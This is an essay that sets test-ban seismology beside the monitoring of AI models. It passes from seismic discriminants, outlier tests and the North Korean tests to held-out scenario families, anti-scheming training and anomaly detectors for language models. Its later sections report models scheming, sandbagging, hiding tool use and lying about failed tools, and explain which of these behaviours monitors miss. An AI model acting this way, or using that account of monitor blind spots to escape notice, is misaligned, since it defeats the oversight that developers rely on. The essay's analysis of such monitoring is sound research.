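In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site from close range. The American technique, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used distant recordings and calibration curves derived before the test to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion of 14 September. By the Kazakh formula, an explosion of that size has a magnitude (mb) of about 6.0, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 360 kilotons. The two formulas differ so much at this size that even a rough measurement next to the device could show which was right.

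The American explosion embarrassed the supporters of CORRTEX, who had argued that seismic estimates were too uncertain to verify the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons from distant recordings. At yields near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance to the cable changes the CORRTEX result by about 50 kilotons.

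The experiment helped independent scientists less than it could have, because the US government refused to release the yields of the Soviet explosion and five earlier tests, even though Moscow had given permission. A Soviet journal helped somewhat by publishing a list of past yields in 1989. A seismic array in Norway had recorded Lg, a strong wave that travels through the Earth's crust, from four of those explosions, and the yields estimated from these recordings were all within 30% of the published ones.

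In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation", and the Senate approved the treaty that September. Van der Vink and Paine blame the long dispute mainly on officials who did not want further limits on testing. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, which the Reagan administration attacked, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had paid for seismic stations in Kazakhstan. The seismic evidence for a larger correction doesn't depend on their account of officials' motives.

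### Adjusting the P/S ratio to a new region

Seismologists call a discriminant transportable if it still works in another region, but Baumgardt, Der and colleagues note in *Development and Investigation of Transportable Regional Discriminants* that the word covers several practices. The best is to recalibrate the discriminant on local earthquakes and explosions. Some analysts apply another region's figures unchanged, which Baumgardt and colleagues consider "not likely to work". In a country without nuclear tests, an analyst has to calibrate on the events that occur there and assume how an explosion would behave.

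Seismologists may use the same name for different waves in different regions. The wave they label Pg is fairly weak in Scandinavia but is the strongest regional P wave in western North America, and Baumgardt and colleagues think it is probably not the same wave in both places. Pulli (1995), in *Transportable Seismic Discriminants*, recalls that several researchers analysed the same data from an event at Novaya Zemlya on 31 December 1992 and reached uncertain or conflicting conclusions.

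The usual way to adjust the ratio is MDAC, which stands for magnitude and distance amplitude correction. Walter, Pasyanos and colleagues (2008), in *Regional Seismic Amplitude Modeling and Tomography for Earthquake-Explosion Discrimination*, fit it to local earthquakes alone. From these they estimate how quickly each type of wave weakens with distance and how an earthquake's spectrum depends on its size. In the simplest version, an earthquake two magnitude units larger has a corner frequency ten times lower. The fitted model then predicts the amplitude that an earthquake of a given size and distance should produce at each frequency. For the P/S ratio, the analyst calculates

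corrected value = log(observed P/S) − log(P/S expected from an earthquake).

Suppose an event has a P/S ratio of 1.6. If earthquakes of that size and distance usually have a ratio of 0.4, the corrected value is log(4), or 0.60, which is suspicious. If the path weakens S waves so much that earthquakes there usually have a ratio of 1.5, the corrected value is only 0.03. The analyst can tell these two cases apart without having recorded any explosions.

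Walter and colleagues tried the method around the Korean peninsula, using data from up to 167 earthquakes and two stations. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test stood out more clearly from the earthquakes as frequency increased, although fewer earthquakes gave usable signals at higher frequencies.

A single correction for each station and region is sometimes too crude. In the Zagros mountains of Iran, two earthquakes of about the same size and distance from the station had very different P/S ratios, and one looked like an explosion. Their waves had probably crossed different rock. With enough overlapping paths, seismologists can map how strongly each patch of crust absorbs waves and calculate a separate correction for each path.

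They can also interpolate between past earthquakes with a method called kriging. It estimates the correction at a new location from the corrected values of nearby earthquakes, giving more weight to those whose values should be most similar. With one nearby earthquake, the formulas are

estimate = r × (value at the earthquake)

remaining uncertainty = s × √(1 − r²),

where s is the usual spread of the values across the region and r is the correlation between the two locations. Suppose the correlation is 0.78 at a distance of 50 km and 0.37 at 200 km. The earthquake then reduces the uncertainty to 63% of s at 50 km, but only to 93% at 200 km. Far from any earthquake, the estimate returns to the regional average and the uncertainty to its full value. An analyst who uses kriging therefore gets a warning when an event happens somewhere without data, which a plain average would not give.

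This warning covers only problems that show up in earthquake data. In *Regional Seismic Identification Research*, Walter, Mayeda and colleagues applied MDAC, calibrated on earthquakes, at two stations in the western United States. It worked as intended on the earthquakes, whose corrected ratios averaged near zero at both stations. But nuclear explosions had higher corrected ratios at one station than at the other, so the same ratio identified them better there, even though both stations are in the same broad geological region. Data from more earthquakes would not necessarily have exposed this difference.

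Walter, Mayeda and colleagues also warn against keeping only the measures that work everywhere. A comparison of the Lg wave's strength at low and high frequencies works well in the western United States but less well in central Asia. Dropping it would make monitoring worse in the places where it helps. This is a good argument for regions where seismologists have recorded explosions, but elsewhere nobody can check whether such a regional measure works.

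### A neural network in an unfamiliar region

Neural networks can find patterns in a recording that no seismologist has thought to measure. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether those patterns hold in another region. It uses recordings of earthquakes and buried chemical explosions from four parts of the western United States, all from stations within 250 km of the event.

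| Region | Explosions | Explosion recordings | Earthquake recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada (granite shots of the Source Physics Experiment) | 5 | 149 | 2,216 |
| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 4,394 | 3,297 |
| Mount St. Helens, Washington | 23 | 1,652 | 26,751 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 2,307 | 4,047 |

The study compared a neural network that received 50 seconds of ground motion, a classifier that used only the P/S ratio between 10 and 18 Hz, and a classifier that combined the network with the ratio. Each of the three judged an event from a single station's recording.

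Kong and colleagues first mixed recordings from three regions and set aside a random 20% for testing. The network had an AUC of 0.99 (the same measure as the AUROC used for deception probes), meaning it misranked about 1% of explosion-earthquake pairs. The P/S ratio alone had an AUC of 0.872, misranking about 13%. Adding the ratio to the network made almost no difference, so a developer relying on this test would have used the network alone.

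They then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each region had served as the test. The network did much worse in regions left out of its training, while the ratio did only slightly worse. The combination also lost accuracy but did best in all four tests. The network had evidently learned something useful about explosions in general, along with a good deal that was true only of the regions it was trained on.

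The random split probably also inflated the network's score in another way. The collection has thousands of recordings of only 90 explosions, so a random split can put one station's recording of an explosion in the training set and a neighbouring station's recording of the same explosion in the test set. A network could then score well by recognising that particular explosion. Kong and colleagues warn that such networks may learn an event's location or timing instead of what distinguishes an explosion.

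The researchers measured which parts of each recording most affected the network's answer. These were mainly the P and S waves, as a seismologist would hope. At greater distances the network also used the scattered waves that arrive later. For earthquakes, the frequencies it relied on fell with distance, perhaps because the small earthquakes in the collection were mostly recorded nearby. If so, the network may have learned a pattern that comes from how the collection was put together.

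The test regions were only somewhat new to the network. All four are in the western United States, and every explosion was chemical and no larger than about magnitude 2.3. The result is therefore weak evidence about a kiloton test in Korea, for much the same reason that agreement between Nevada and the Sahara was weak evidence about Kazakhstan. Four regions is also a small sample. Even if they were independent draws, a method that wins in only about half of all regions could plausibly win in all four. Testing on a few recordings from each of ten more regions might rule out a success rate that low.

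Many studies use an easier split. In *PRIME-DP*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a large model on Chinese recordings from 2009 to 2019 and tested it on recordings from 2021 and 2022. This tests whether the model works on later recordings, but not whether it works in a region it has never seen. Natural earthquakes made up 99.5% of the events, so they preferred to train the model further on local data before using it to tell event types apart. After further training on recordings from Inner Mongolia, it classified 95.1% of events correctly. This approach is sensible where mining blasts are common, but it can't be used for a type of event that has never happened in the region.

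### Holding out families of scenarios

For an AI model's behaviour, the counterpart of a region is a family of scenarios that share a structure, such as all those in which the model could hide a mistake from its user. A developer can hold out a family by keeping all its scenarios out of training and then testing the model on them. If the developer instead generates a thousand variations on one idea and splits them at random between training and testing, the test will contain near-copies of training examples, as it could have for Kong's network.

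The best-known test of this kind comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a collaboration between the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained models to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. They then measured how often the models took covert actions in 26 evaluations, spanning more than 180 environments, that differed substantially from the training. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

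This is a large improvement on unfamiliar material, and much better evidence than a score on the training scenarios. But an average can hide a high rate in a single evaluation. If the 26 evaluations counted equally, an average of 0.4% could mean that the model misbehaved 0.4% of the time in each, or about 10% of the time in one and never in the others. A developer worried about a condition that has never been observed should care more about the worst family than the average one, since nobody knows which family the new condition will resemble. Schoen and colleagues still found misbehaviour when they searched further, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

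In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

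The gap between the test and the audits resembles the gap between Kong's two ways of splitting the data. Without the audits, training directly on test-like cases would have looked successful. Teaching a model reasons is only weakly comparable to giving a network the P/S ratio. Both may supply something that holds more widely, but nobody has shown why learning reasons should change what a model does in an unfamiliar situation.

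Choosing scenario families is harder than choosing regions. Geologists can tell in advance that the mantle is colder under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, but developers have no agreed list of the properties that affect a model's behaviour. A medical family and a software family may look unrelated but share features such as short conversations, obvious temptations or a single language model that wrote them all. Their results would then agree, as those from Nevada and the Sahara did. Developers can at least vary such features and hold out one value at a time, such as by training only on short tasks and testing on long ones.

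Developers also have no equivalent of the distances that kriging uses. Two earthquakes 50 km apart share most of their path to a station, so their corrections should be similar. A developer could measure how similar the texts of two scenarios are, but changing one sentence, such as one saying whether the model's actions are reversible, might alter the model's behaviour more than changing the whole setting. Before relying on a measure of distance, the developer would have to show that prediction errors on held-out families grow with it.

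### From one model version to the next

Even a result that holds across scenarios is direct evidence only about the model tested. Developers replace their models every few months, so they often have to decide how much of that evidence applies to the new version.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT suggest caution, since some kinds of misbehaviour became much more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while others became rarer.

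How much carries over to a new model version probably depends on what changed. If the new version is the old one with a little extra training, its internal activity may be similar enough for an existing probe to work. If the developer trained a new network from scratch, the old probe's weights are meaningless, because the same position in the list of activations may represent something different. The developer then has to fit a new probe, much as seismologists calibrate each station separately. A training method may carry over better than a probe, since the developer can apply it again and check that it has the same effect. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used older models, so they are a reason to try the method on a current one and measure the result.

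Developers can also hold out model versions. For each past release, they would build the test or forecast using only earlier versions, then score it on that release. This would show how quickly their evidence goes out of date. However, each release adds only one case, and a change in the training method could make the earlier cases a poor guide.

An easier check is to run the old and new versions on the same ordinary tasks and adjust for any difference, as MDAC does with earthquakes. A large difference would be a good reason to repeat the more demanding tests, but a small one would be less informative. After correction, measurements from the two American stations matched for earthquakes but still differed for explosions. Similarly, two versions of a model could behave the same on everyday work but differently when they first have a chance to switch off their monitoring.

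## Calibrating on ordinary cases alone

Seismologists can use MDAC to work out the normal P/S ratio for a region from earthquakes alone. They can use the same earthquakes to decide how far from normal an event must be before it deserves a closer look. This is an outlier test, which is calibrated only on the ordinary class, here earthquakes, and flags whatever does not fit.

An ordinary classifier needs examples of both classes. Anderson and Taylor point out in *Application of Regularized Discrimination Analysis to Regional Seismic Event Identification* that monitors often cannot use such a classifier, because most stations have recorded few or no nuclear explosions.

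### Measuring how unusual an event is

With one discriminant, an analyst can count how many standard deviations an event lies from the earthquake average. With several, the analyst also has to know how the discriminants vary together. Anderson and Taylor compare this to height and weight. Many people are six feet tall and many weigh 120 pounds, but it is unusual for a six-foot person to weigh 120 pounds.

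The standard measure that allows for this is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of the event's discriminants and μ is the list of earthquake averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the spread of each discriminant and the strength of the link between each pair. For two discriminants that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

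D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²).

If the discriminants of earthquakes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and there are enough earthquakes to estimate μ and Σ well, D² follows the chi-squared distribution. The analyst can therefore choose a false alarm rate and look up the threshold that produces it. For two discriminants and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 9.21.

Suppose the two discriminants are P/S ratios in neighbouring frequency bands, with a correlation of 0.8, and an event is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other. Neither value is unusual alone, since about 13% of earthquakes lie at least that far from the average on any one discriminant. Together they give a D² of 22.5, far above the threshold. An analyst who ignored the correlation would get 4.5 and not flag the event. Ignoring the correlation can also cause a false alarm. An event 2.5 standard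 deviations above average on both discriminants has a D² of 6.9, which is below the threshold, but the analyst would get 12.5.

Very strong correlations make the test unstable. With a correlation of 0.99, an event only 0.3 above average on one measure and 0.3 below on the other has a D² of 18. With a correlation of 0.97, it has a D² of 6, so a small error in estimating the correlation determines whether the analyst flags it. Anderson and Taylor address this by weakening the estimated correlations slightly. Weakening them by 5% lowers the D² values to 3.0 and 2.3, so the event passes either way.

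They tried this on 412 earthquakes and four explosions. A small adjustment reduced false alarms, and the explosions still stood out clearly. But with only four explosions, they could not reasonably estimate how many the test would miss. Every outlier test has this limitation, because ordinary cases are enough to set the false alarm rate but not to estimate the detection rate, which requires examples of the dangerous cases.

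In 1996 Mark Fisk and colleagues measured both rates in places where stations had recorded explosions. They used P/S ratios between 3 and 8 Hz from stations in Norway, Germany, China and the western United States, and set a target false alarm rate of 1%. The test flagged 209 of 229 explosions (91%), with regional rates from 87% to 100%. It also flagged two of the 143 earthquakes (1.4%), close to the target, but two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

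This is good evidence that a threshold set using earthquakes alone can be useful in quite different kinds of geology. The 91% is less directly useful, because the explosions included quarry blasts as well as nuclear tests. A country's first nuclear test could be easier or harder to detect than that mixture.

### From outliers to categories

An outlier test does not identify the type of event it flags. In *A Mathematical Statistics Formulation of the Teleseismic Explosion Identification Problem*, Anderson, Fagan and colleagues (2007) developed a method that combines several discriminants to decide an event's type. Seismologists now call this method the event categorization matrix.

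The method starts by assuming the event was an explosion. For each discriminant, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability that an explosion would give a measurement at least as far from what theory predicts. If the arrival times clearly put an event 30 km down, its p-value for depth is close to zero, which counts against an explosion. A moderate or large p-value is consistent with one. The 2007 version used depth from arrival times, depth from echoes, mb against Ms, and the direction of the first P-wave motion. Anderson, Fagan and colleagues demonstrated it on 102 distant events with an mb of 5 to 6.5.

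The second step compares the event's whole set of p-values with those of past explosions, shallow earthquakes and deep earthquakes. In *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*, Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2025) describe the possible outcomes. If the event is unlike every category except explosions, the matrix classes it as an explosion. If it could belong to several categories, it is indeterminate and a person has to decide. If it fits none of them, it is undefined.

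The underlying statistics let analysts move gradually from an outlier test to a classifier. Without any explosions, they can only measure an event's distance from the earthquakes. Once they have a few, they can estimate the average explosion, but not how explosions vary around it. They then use

covariance for explosions = (1 − g) × (estimate from explosions alone) + g × (estimate from all categories together).

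When few explosions have been recorded, g should be close to 1, so that their covariance is estimated mostly from the other events. As more explosions are recorded, analysts can lower g towards zero.

The original matrix can be trained only on events with every measurement. Koermer and colleagues had 280 events and five discriminants, but 54% of the measurements were missing and only 25 events were complete. Their Bayesian version fills each gap with thousands of plausible values, based on the available measurements, and averages the results. It then gives a probability for each category, and the user decides how serious each kind of mistake is.

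| Method | Explosions missed | Earthquakes classed as explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix, complete events only | 51% | 1% |
| Bayesian, complete events only | 41% | 3% |
| Bayesian, all events | 12% | 18% |
| Bayesian, all events, missed explosions cost double | 9% | 24% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the original matrix because Koermer and colleagues counted its indeterminate events as non-explosions, whereas in practice a person would examine them. The researchers also doubt the Bayesian version's assumption that measurements are missing at random, since a weak explosion is likely to have more missing measurements than a strong one.

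The 18% would be a serious problem in routine monitoring, where explosions are a tiny share of events. The model took its starting probabilities from its training data, and 155 of the 280 events in the collection were explosions. A model that started from a realistic share of explosions would flag far fewer earthquakes but miss more explosions.

### What a flag is worth

With about 7,000 earthquakes a year of mb 4 or more, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 70. Suppose that one secret nuclear test also takes place, and that the outlier test has a 91% chance of flagging it. The share of flags that are right is then

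0.91 ÷ (70 + 0.91) = 1.3%.

About 99 in every 100 flags would be earthquakes, even though the test is wrong about only one earthquake in 100.

There are over 60,000 earthquakes a year at mb 3 and above, so the test would produce at least 600 false alarms. Only about one flag in 660 (0.15%) would be right. Even that is too optimistic, because there are also a few hundred mining explosions of that size each year. If there were 300 and the test flagged 91% of them, the share of correct flags would fall to 0.1%. Small nuclear tests would probably also be flagged less than 91% of the time.

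An analyst could demand stronger evidence before flagging an event. For a flag at mb 4 to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 7,700. The higher threshold would miss more explosions, and it would depend on the shape of the distribution far from the average, where there are hardly any earthquakes to check that shape against.

Checking the flagged events with a different method works better. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made independent errors, it would reduce the 70 false alarms to about 0.7 on average. An event flagged by both tests would be an explosion about 54% of the time. Real measurements are seldom fully independent, though, because an earthquake at an odd depth or on an unusual fault may cause errors in several of them at once.

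For this reason, a flag should lead to a special study, not an accusation. Bowers and Selby like outlier tests because they let analysts concentrate on suspicious events in regions of interest. A team could plausibly examine seventy flags a year by hand, since that is little more than one a week, whereas six hundred a year is nearly two a day.

Many flags will have an innocent explanation that analysts already know. Tremors caused by rock giving way in a mine look like explosions on many of the traditional discriminants. Bowers and Selby cite research suggesting that analysts can identify these tremors by combining the direction of the first P-wave motion, modelling of the waves and regional P/S ratios. D² also treats unusually high and low values alike, so it will flag an event with an unusually low P/S ratio, although explosions should have high ones.

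### Outlier tests for AI models

AI developers also have many ordinary cases, so several research groups have calculated the same distance using a language model's activations. Activations from ordinary work take the place of the earthquake data.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and by a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted detectors to the models' activations on easy questions with four names from the first group. Then they tested whether the detectors could identify use of the faulty rule on hard questions with names not used in the fitting.

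The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.976 to 1.000. On other tasks, the results depended on the model. For questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.909 for Mistral 7B but 0.494, no better than chance, for Llama 3.1 8B, although both models had learned to switch to the faulty rule. No detector worked for every model and task. Detectors had usually done better in an earlier version that used only one name for each mode, probably because the name revealed the answer.

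Different detectors also tended to fail together. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two others that used activations differently. A developer who ran all three would gain much less than a seismologist does by adding mb and Ms to a P/S ratio.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Companies often use guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The training data for commercial guard models already covers many kinds of failure, so it is hard to find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on about 85,000 conversations, excluding seven kinds of failure.

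They then fitted a normal distribution to the guard model's activations on safe conversations, and added the Mahalanobis distance to its score. They set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B were:

| Conversations | Flagged by guard model alone | Flagged with distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of a familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.3% |
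| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmless, but in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Adding the distance raised the average detection rate for the seven new failures from 31.3% to 38.1% and required no examples of those failures. But a developer who had seen only the 91% detection rate for familiar failures would have been far too confident in the monitor.

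Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used a more local definition of "ordinary", based on clusters of similar harmless examples. For each of six models, they took about 206,000 harmless examples, converted the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and clustered the examples. The simpler of their two detectors measures how far a new example is from the centre of the nearest cluster. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe material, depending on the model, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%. The probe did better because it had been trained on examples of the danger, so it would presumably lose some of its lead on a danger missing from its labels.

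Base rates are as unfavourable for AI as for seismology. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, about 16 replies in 100,000 contained disallowed material on violent wrongdoing. A monitor with a 38% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag about six of those 16, along with 1,000 harmless replies, so 0.6% of its flags would be correct. The developer has an advantage in the special study, because it can read the conversation, replay it with one detail changed or check what the tools returned. But these checks take time, and a model that is controlling equipment may already have acted.

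### Unusual but harmless

Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations were translations of harmless ones from the familiar test set. The detector still flagged almost all of them, because it had learned what was ordinary from other material. A false alarm rate of 1% can be relied on only for cases like those used to set it, just as a threshold based on Nevada's earthquakes may be wrong for Korea's.

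The problem was easy to fix here. Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined "ordinary", and the false alarm rate for Swahili fell to 7.6% with no loss in average detection. They argue that developers can remove false alarms this way after checking that the material is harmless. That seems right for anything that recurs, such as a language.

Even on familiar material, the overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between clusters. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues examined the 98 clusters with at least ten harmless examples. The threshold that flagged 5% of harmless examples overall flagged none in 71 of these clusters and more than half in seven. Users whose ordinary requests fell in those seven clusters would have been flagged more than half the time.

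The six models also gave false alarms on 12% to 92% of examples from two new kinds of harmless text. For three of the models, harmless material, including these new kinds, usually looked more unusual than unsafe material. Chen and colleagues cut the false alarms on the new text to 4.1% or less by adjusting the scores within each cluster, but the adjustment used 1% of the unsafe data as well as 1% of the new harmless data. This moved their detector from outlier detection towards classification, like the event categorization matrix. A developer worried about a condition that has never been observed has no unsafe examples to use for such an adjustment.

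The first time a model gets control of a real power grid, almost everything in its input will be new. A detector fitted to office work would probably raise an alarm whether the model behaved well or badly. The developer could instead fit the detector to weeks of uneventful operation on the same grid, the equivalent of local earthquakes in test-ban seismology. The detector might pick up a change in the model's behaviour, but a grid failure would also look unusual, even if the model handled it perfectly.

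Unfamiliar style can make a detector look better than it is. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector to about 40,000 harmless prompts in *Trust The Typical* and tested it on 18 benchmarks, setting each threshold to catch 95% of the harmful texts. On one collection of offensive language, the better of two versions wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless texts. On BeaverTails, which includes requests for harmful content, the two versions wrongly flagged 78% and 88%.

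In these tests the harmless texts came from the same sources as the training prompts, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere. The detector could therefore have separated social media posts from instructions by their style, whether or not the posts were offensive. Style would not have helped it detect harmful requests that read like ordinary instructions, which may be why the results on them were so much worse. A fairer test would include harmless posts from the same social media sites.

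### Dangerous but ordinary

In Feng and colleagues' training data, every call to a software tool succeeded. In one of the test sets, a call fails or the tool doesn't exist, and the model responds as if the call had succeeded. The combined monitor caught 2.7% of these deceptive responses.

Another detector the researchers tried makes the failure easier to understand. It averages perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each piece of a text is according to a language model, over the whole conversation. A sycophantic reply raises the average because it is full of unusual words, but a lie about a tool may be one plain sentence in a routine exchange, which barely changes it.

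A danger can also fail to show up in a model's activations. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near the same line, so measuring the distance from familiar conversations added little. The researchers suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that made no difference in training. If so, the detector may receive almost identical numbers for two situations that a person would consider very different.

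Helium-1, the deep Soviet explosion that looked like an earthquake, is a similar case in seismology. An outlier test based on the P/S ratio would not have flagged it, because its ratio fell within the range for earthquakes. Data from more earthquakes would have made that range more precise, but Helium-1 would still have been inside it.

Chen and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a moderate number of harmless examples is enough to learn the pattern of harmless activity. But they say harmless data cannot show whether unsafe activity falls outside that pattern. They also advise against relying on such detectors alone. An operator who tires of false alarms may raise the threshold, and would then miss more real dangers.

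The calibration data may also already contain the behavior the detector is meant to catch. Nuclear tests are so rare that a seismologist can be fairly sure a list of several hundred local earthquakes includes no secret tests. A developer cannot be as sure that several hundred thousand ordinary conversations include no misbehavior. If the model has occasionally misled users without anyone noticing, the detector will have learned to treat that as normal.

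## Checking against the few real cases

Only real nuclear tests can show how often a method identifies one, and ten have taken place since the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. Seismologists were already using their main discriminants by then, so these tests are a reasonably fair check on them. Both the comparison of mb with Ms and the P/S ratio distinguished India's test of 11 May 1998 from earthquakes. The discriminants worked less well on the tests in Pakistan and North Korea.

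### Pakistan's test and the wrong P waves

For Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998, the prototype of the Vienna centre measured an mb of 4.9 and an Ms of 3.6. The experimental screening line, Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2, gives an Ms of about 3.9 at that mb. The measured Ms was below the line, so the event correctly stayed on the list of possible explosions. But Bowers and Selby note that it looked more like an earthquake than did the vast majority of the explosions considered in developing the rule. Stations in Saudi Arabia and Thailand recorded strong Love waves, a sign of tectonic release, and the P waves at most distant stations were unusually complicated for an explosion.

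In 2001, Jenkins and Sereno reported what seemed to be an outright failure of the P/S ratio. A year later, Bowers and others found the likely reason, a software mix-up involving an earthquake's P waves.

A government relying on the software would still have received the wrong answer, although strictly speaking the discriminant did not fail, because nobody had measured it. Any estimate of how often a monitoring system will work has to count such errors, even if they are no reason to give up on the P/S ratio. The system's record should also include the masked surface waves of Pakistan's test of 30 May.

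### Six tests in North Korea

Seismologists dealt with two false alarms before North Korea's first nuclear test. In April 2004 an explosion wrecked the area around Ryongchon railway station. Press reports, apparently based on seismology, described a much larger explosion than the government had admitted, but analysts found no seismic signal they could convincingly link to it. That September the press reported a mushroom cloud near the Chinese border. The only seismic event in the area was more than 100 km from the supposed cloud, which was probably a natural formation.

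The first real case, the nuclear test of 9 October 2006, took place where there had been no earlier explosions. A station in northeast China recorded a clear Rg wave, which indicates a shallow source, and two research groups found that the P/S ratio was outside the range for earthquakes. The magnitudes were less conclusive, because an mb of 3.94 and an Ms of 2.83 put the test at the edge of the range for earthquakes.

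Five more tests followed. *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions on the mb:Ms Criterion* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2021) reports that comparing mb with Ms failed on the first five of the six tests and worked only on the last. The P/S ratio worked on all six. The yields below are estimates by Yao and colleagues, listed on the web page *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, and the largest is uncertain by almost half.

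| Test | Estimated yield (kilotons) | mb against Ms | P/S ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.5 | Missed | Identified |
| 25 May 2009 | 8 | Missed | Identified |
| 12 February 2013 | 14 | Missed | Identified |
| 6 January 2016 | 11 | Missed | Identified |
| 9 September 2016 | 18 | Missed | Identified |
| 3 September 2017 | 109 | Identified | Identified |

The P/S results come from *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*, by Walter, Dodge and colleagues. They used the same Chinese station and frequencies of 2 to 4 Hz, and corrected each event for size and distance. They left out earthquakes whose waves had crossed the oceanic crust under the Sea of Japan, because that crust can block S waves.

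North Korea buried some of these devices deep for their size. The last five tests had estimated scaled depths of about 160 to 350, compared with the usual 120 in Nevada. Helium-1 and some other deeply buried Soviet explosions had looked like earthquakes on the P/S ratio, so the North Korean tests could easily have done so too, but they did not. Walter and colleagues find this encouraging but cannot explain why the Soviet explosions were different.

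The ground shook again about eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test. Modelling of longer-period waves showed that this was a collapse, probably of the cavity the bomb had made. Its P/S ratio was in the range for earthquakes, so the test based on that ratio correctly did not flag it as an explosion. Six small events near the site later that year also had earthquake-like ratios, but they are weaker evidence because Walter and colleagues call them "probable earthquakes" partly on the basis of those ratios. Counting them as successes would therefore be circular. AI developers run the same risk when they use one model both to flag misbehaviour and to produce the labels for checking those flags.

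Another method separated the tests from other events. It computes the seismograms that millions of possible sources would produce and finds the source whose seismograms best fit the recordings. The result falls on a scale from −90° for a pure implosion to 90° for a pure explosion. Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, show best fits of 53° to 66° for the six tests, −76° for the collapse and −3° for two South Korean earthquakes.

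Xu and colleagues used synthetic seismograms to investigate why the magnitudes failed. In their simulations, damage to the rock around an explosion weakens its surface waves. They explain that the first five tests did little damage, so their Ms stayed high, while the sixth did a lot. They put the change at an mb of about 5, which can only be approximate because the Vienna centre gave the fifth test an mb of 5.1. The explanation is plausible, but they developed it after all six results were known. The conference abstract *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) cites the unusually high Ms of the first three tests as a sign that the physical basis of the comparison was still not fully understood.

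### Revising the magnitude rule

The old screening line had a slope of 1.25. Its designers assumed that mb and Ms grow at different rates as yield increases, but Mueller and Murphy's source model suggests that they grow at the same rate. If so, the line falls faster than the explosions do as magnitude decreases, and a small enough explosion lies above it, among the earthquakes.

The designers had also converted magnitudes incorrectly. They had few explosion measurements from the Vienna centre, so they started from those in an American bulletin. For earthquakes, the centre's mb was on average 0.4 lower than the American one, and they assumed the same for explosions. Later studies found almost no difference for explosions. The mistake happened to raise the line, which made the rule more cautious, but it shows that a correction learned from ordinary events can be wrong for rare ones.

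After the tests of 2006 and 2009, Selby, Marshall and Bowers recommended a slope of 1, in a paper published in 2012. The rule in the centre's manual now screens an event out as natural only if

mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64,

where σ is the uncertainty of the measurement. Ignoring that safety margin, the new line is Ms = mb − 0.64. At an mb of 4, the old line was at 2.80 and the new one is at 3.36. To be screened out, an event of that size now needs surface waves more than three and a half times as strong.

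| Event | mb | Ms | Height above old line | mb − Ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's test, 28 May 1998 | 4.9 | 3.44 | −0.5 | 1.46 |
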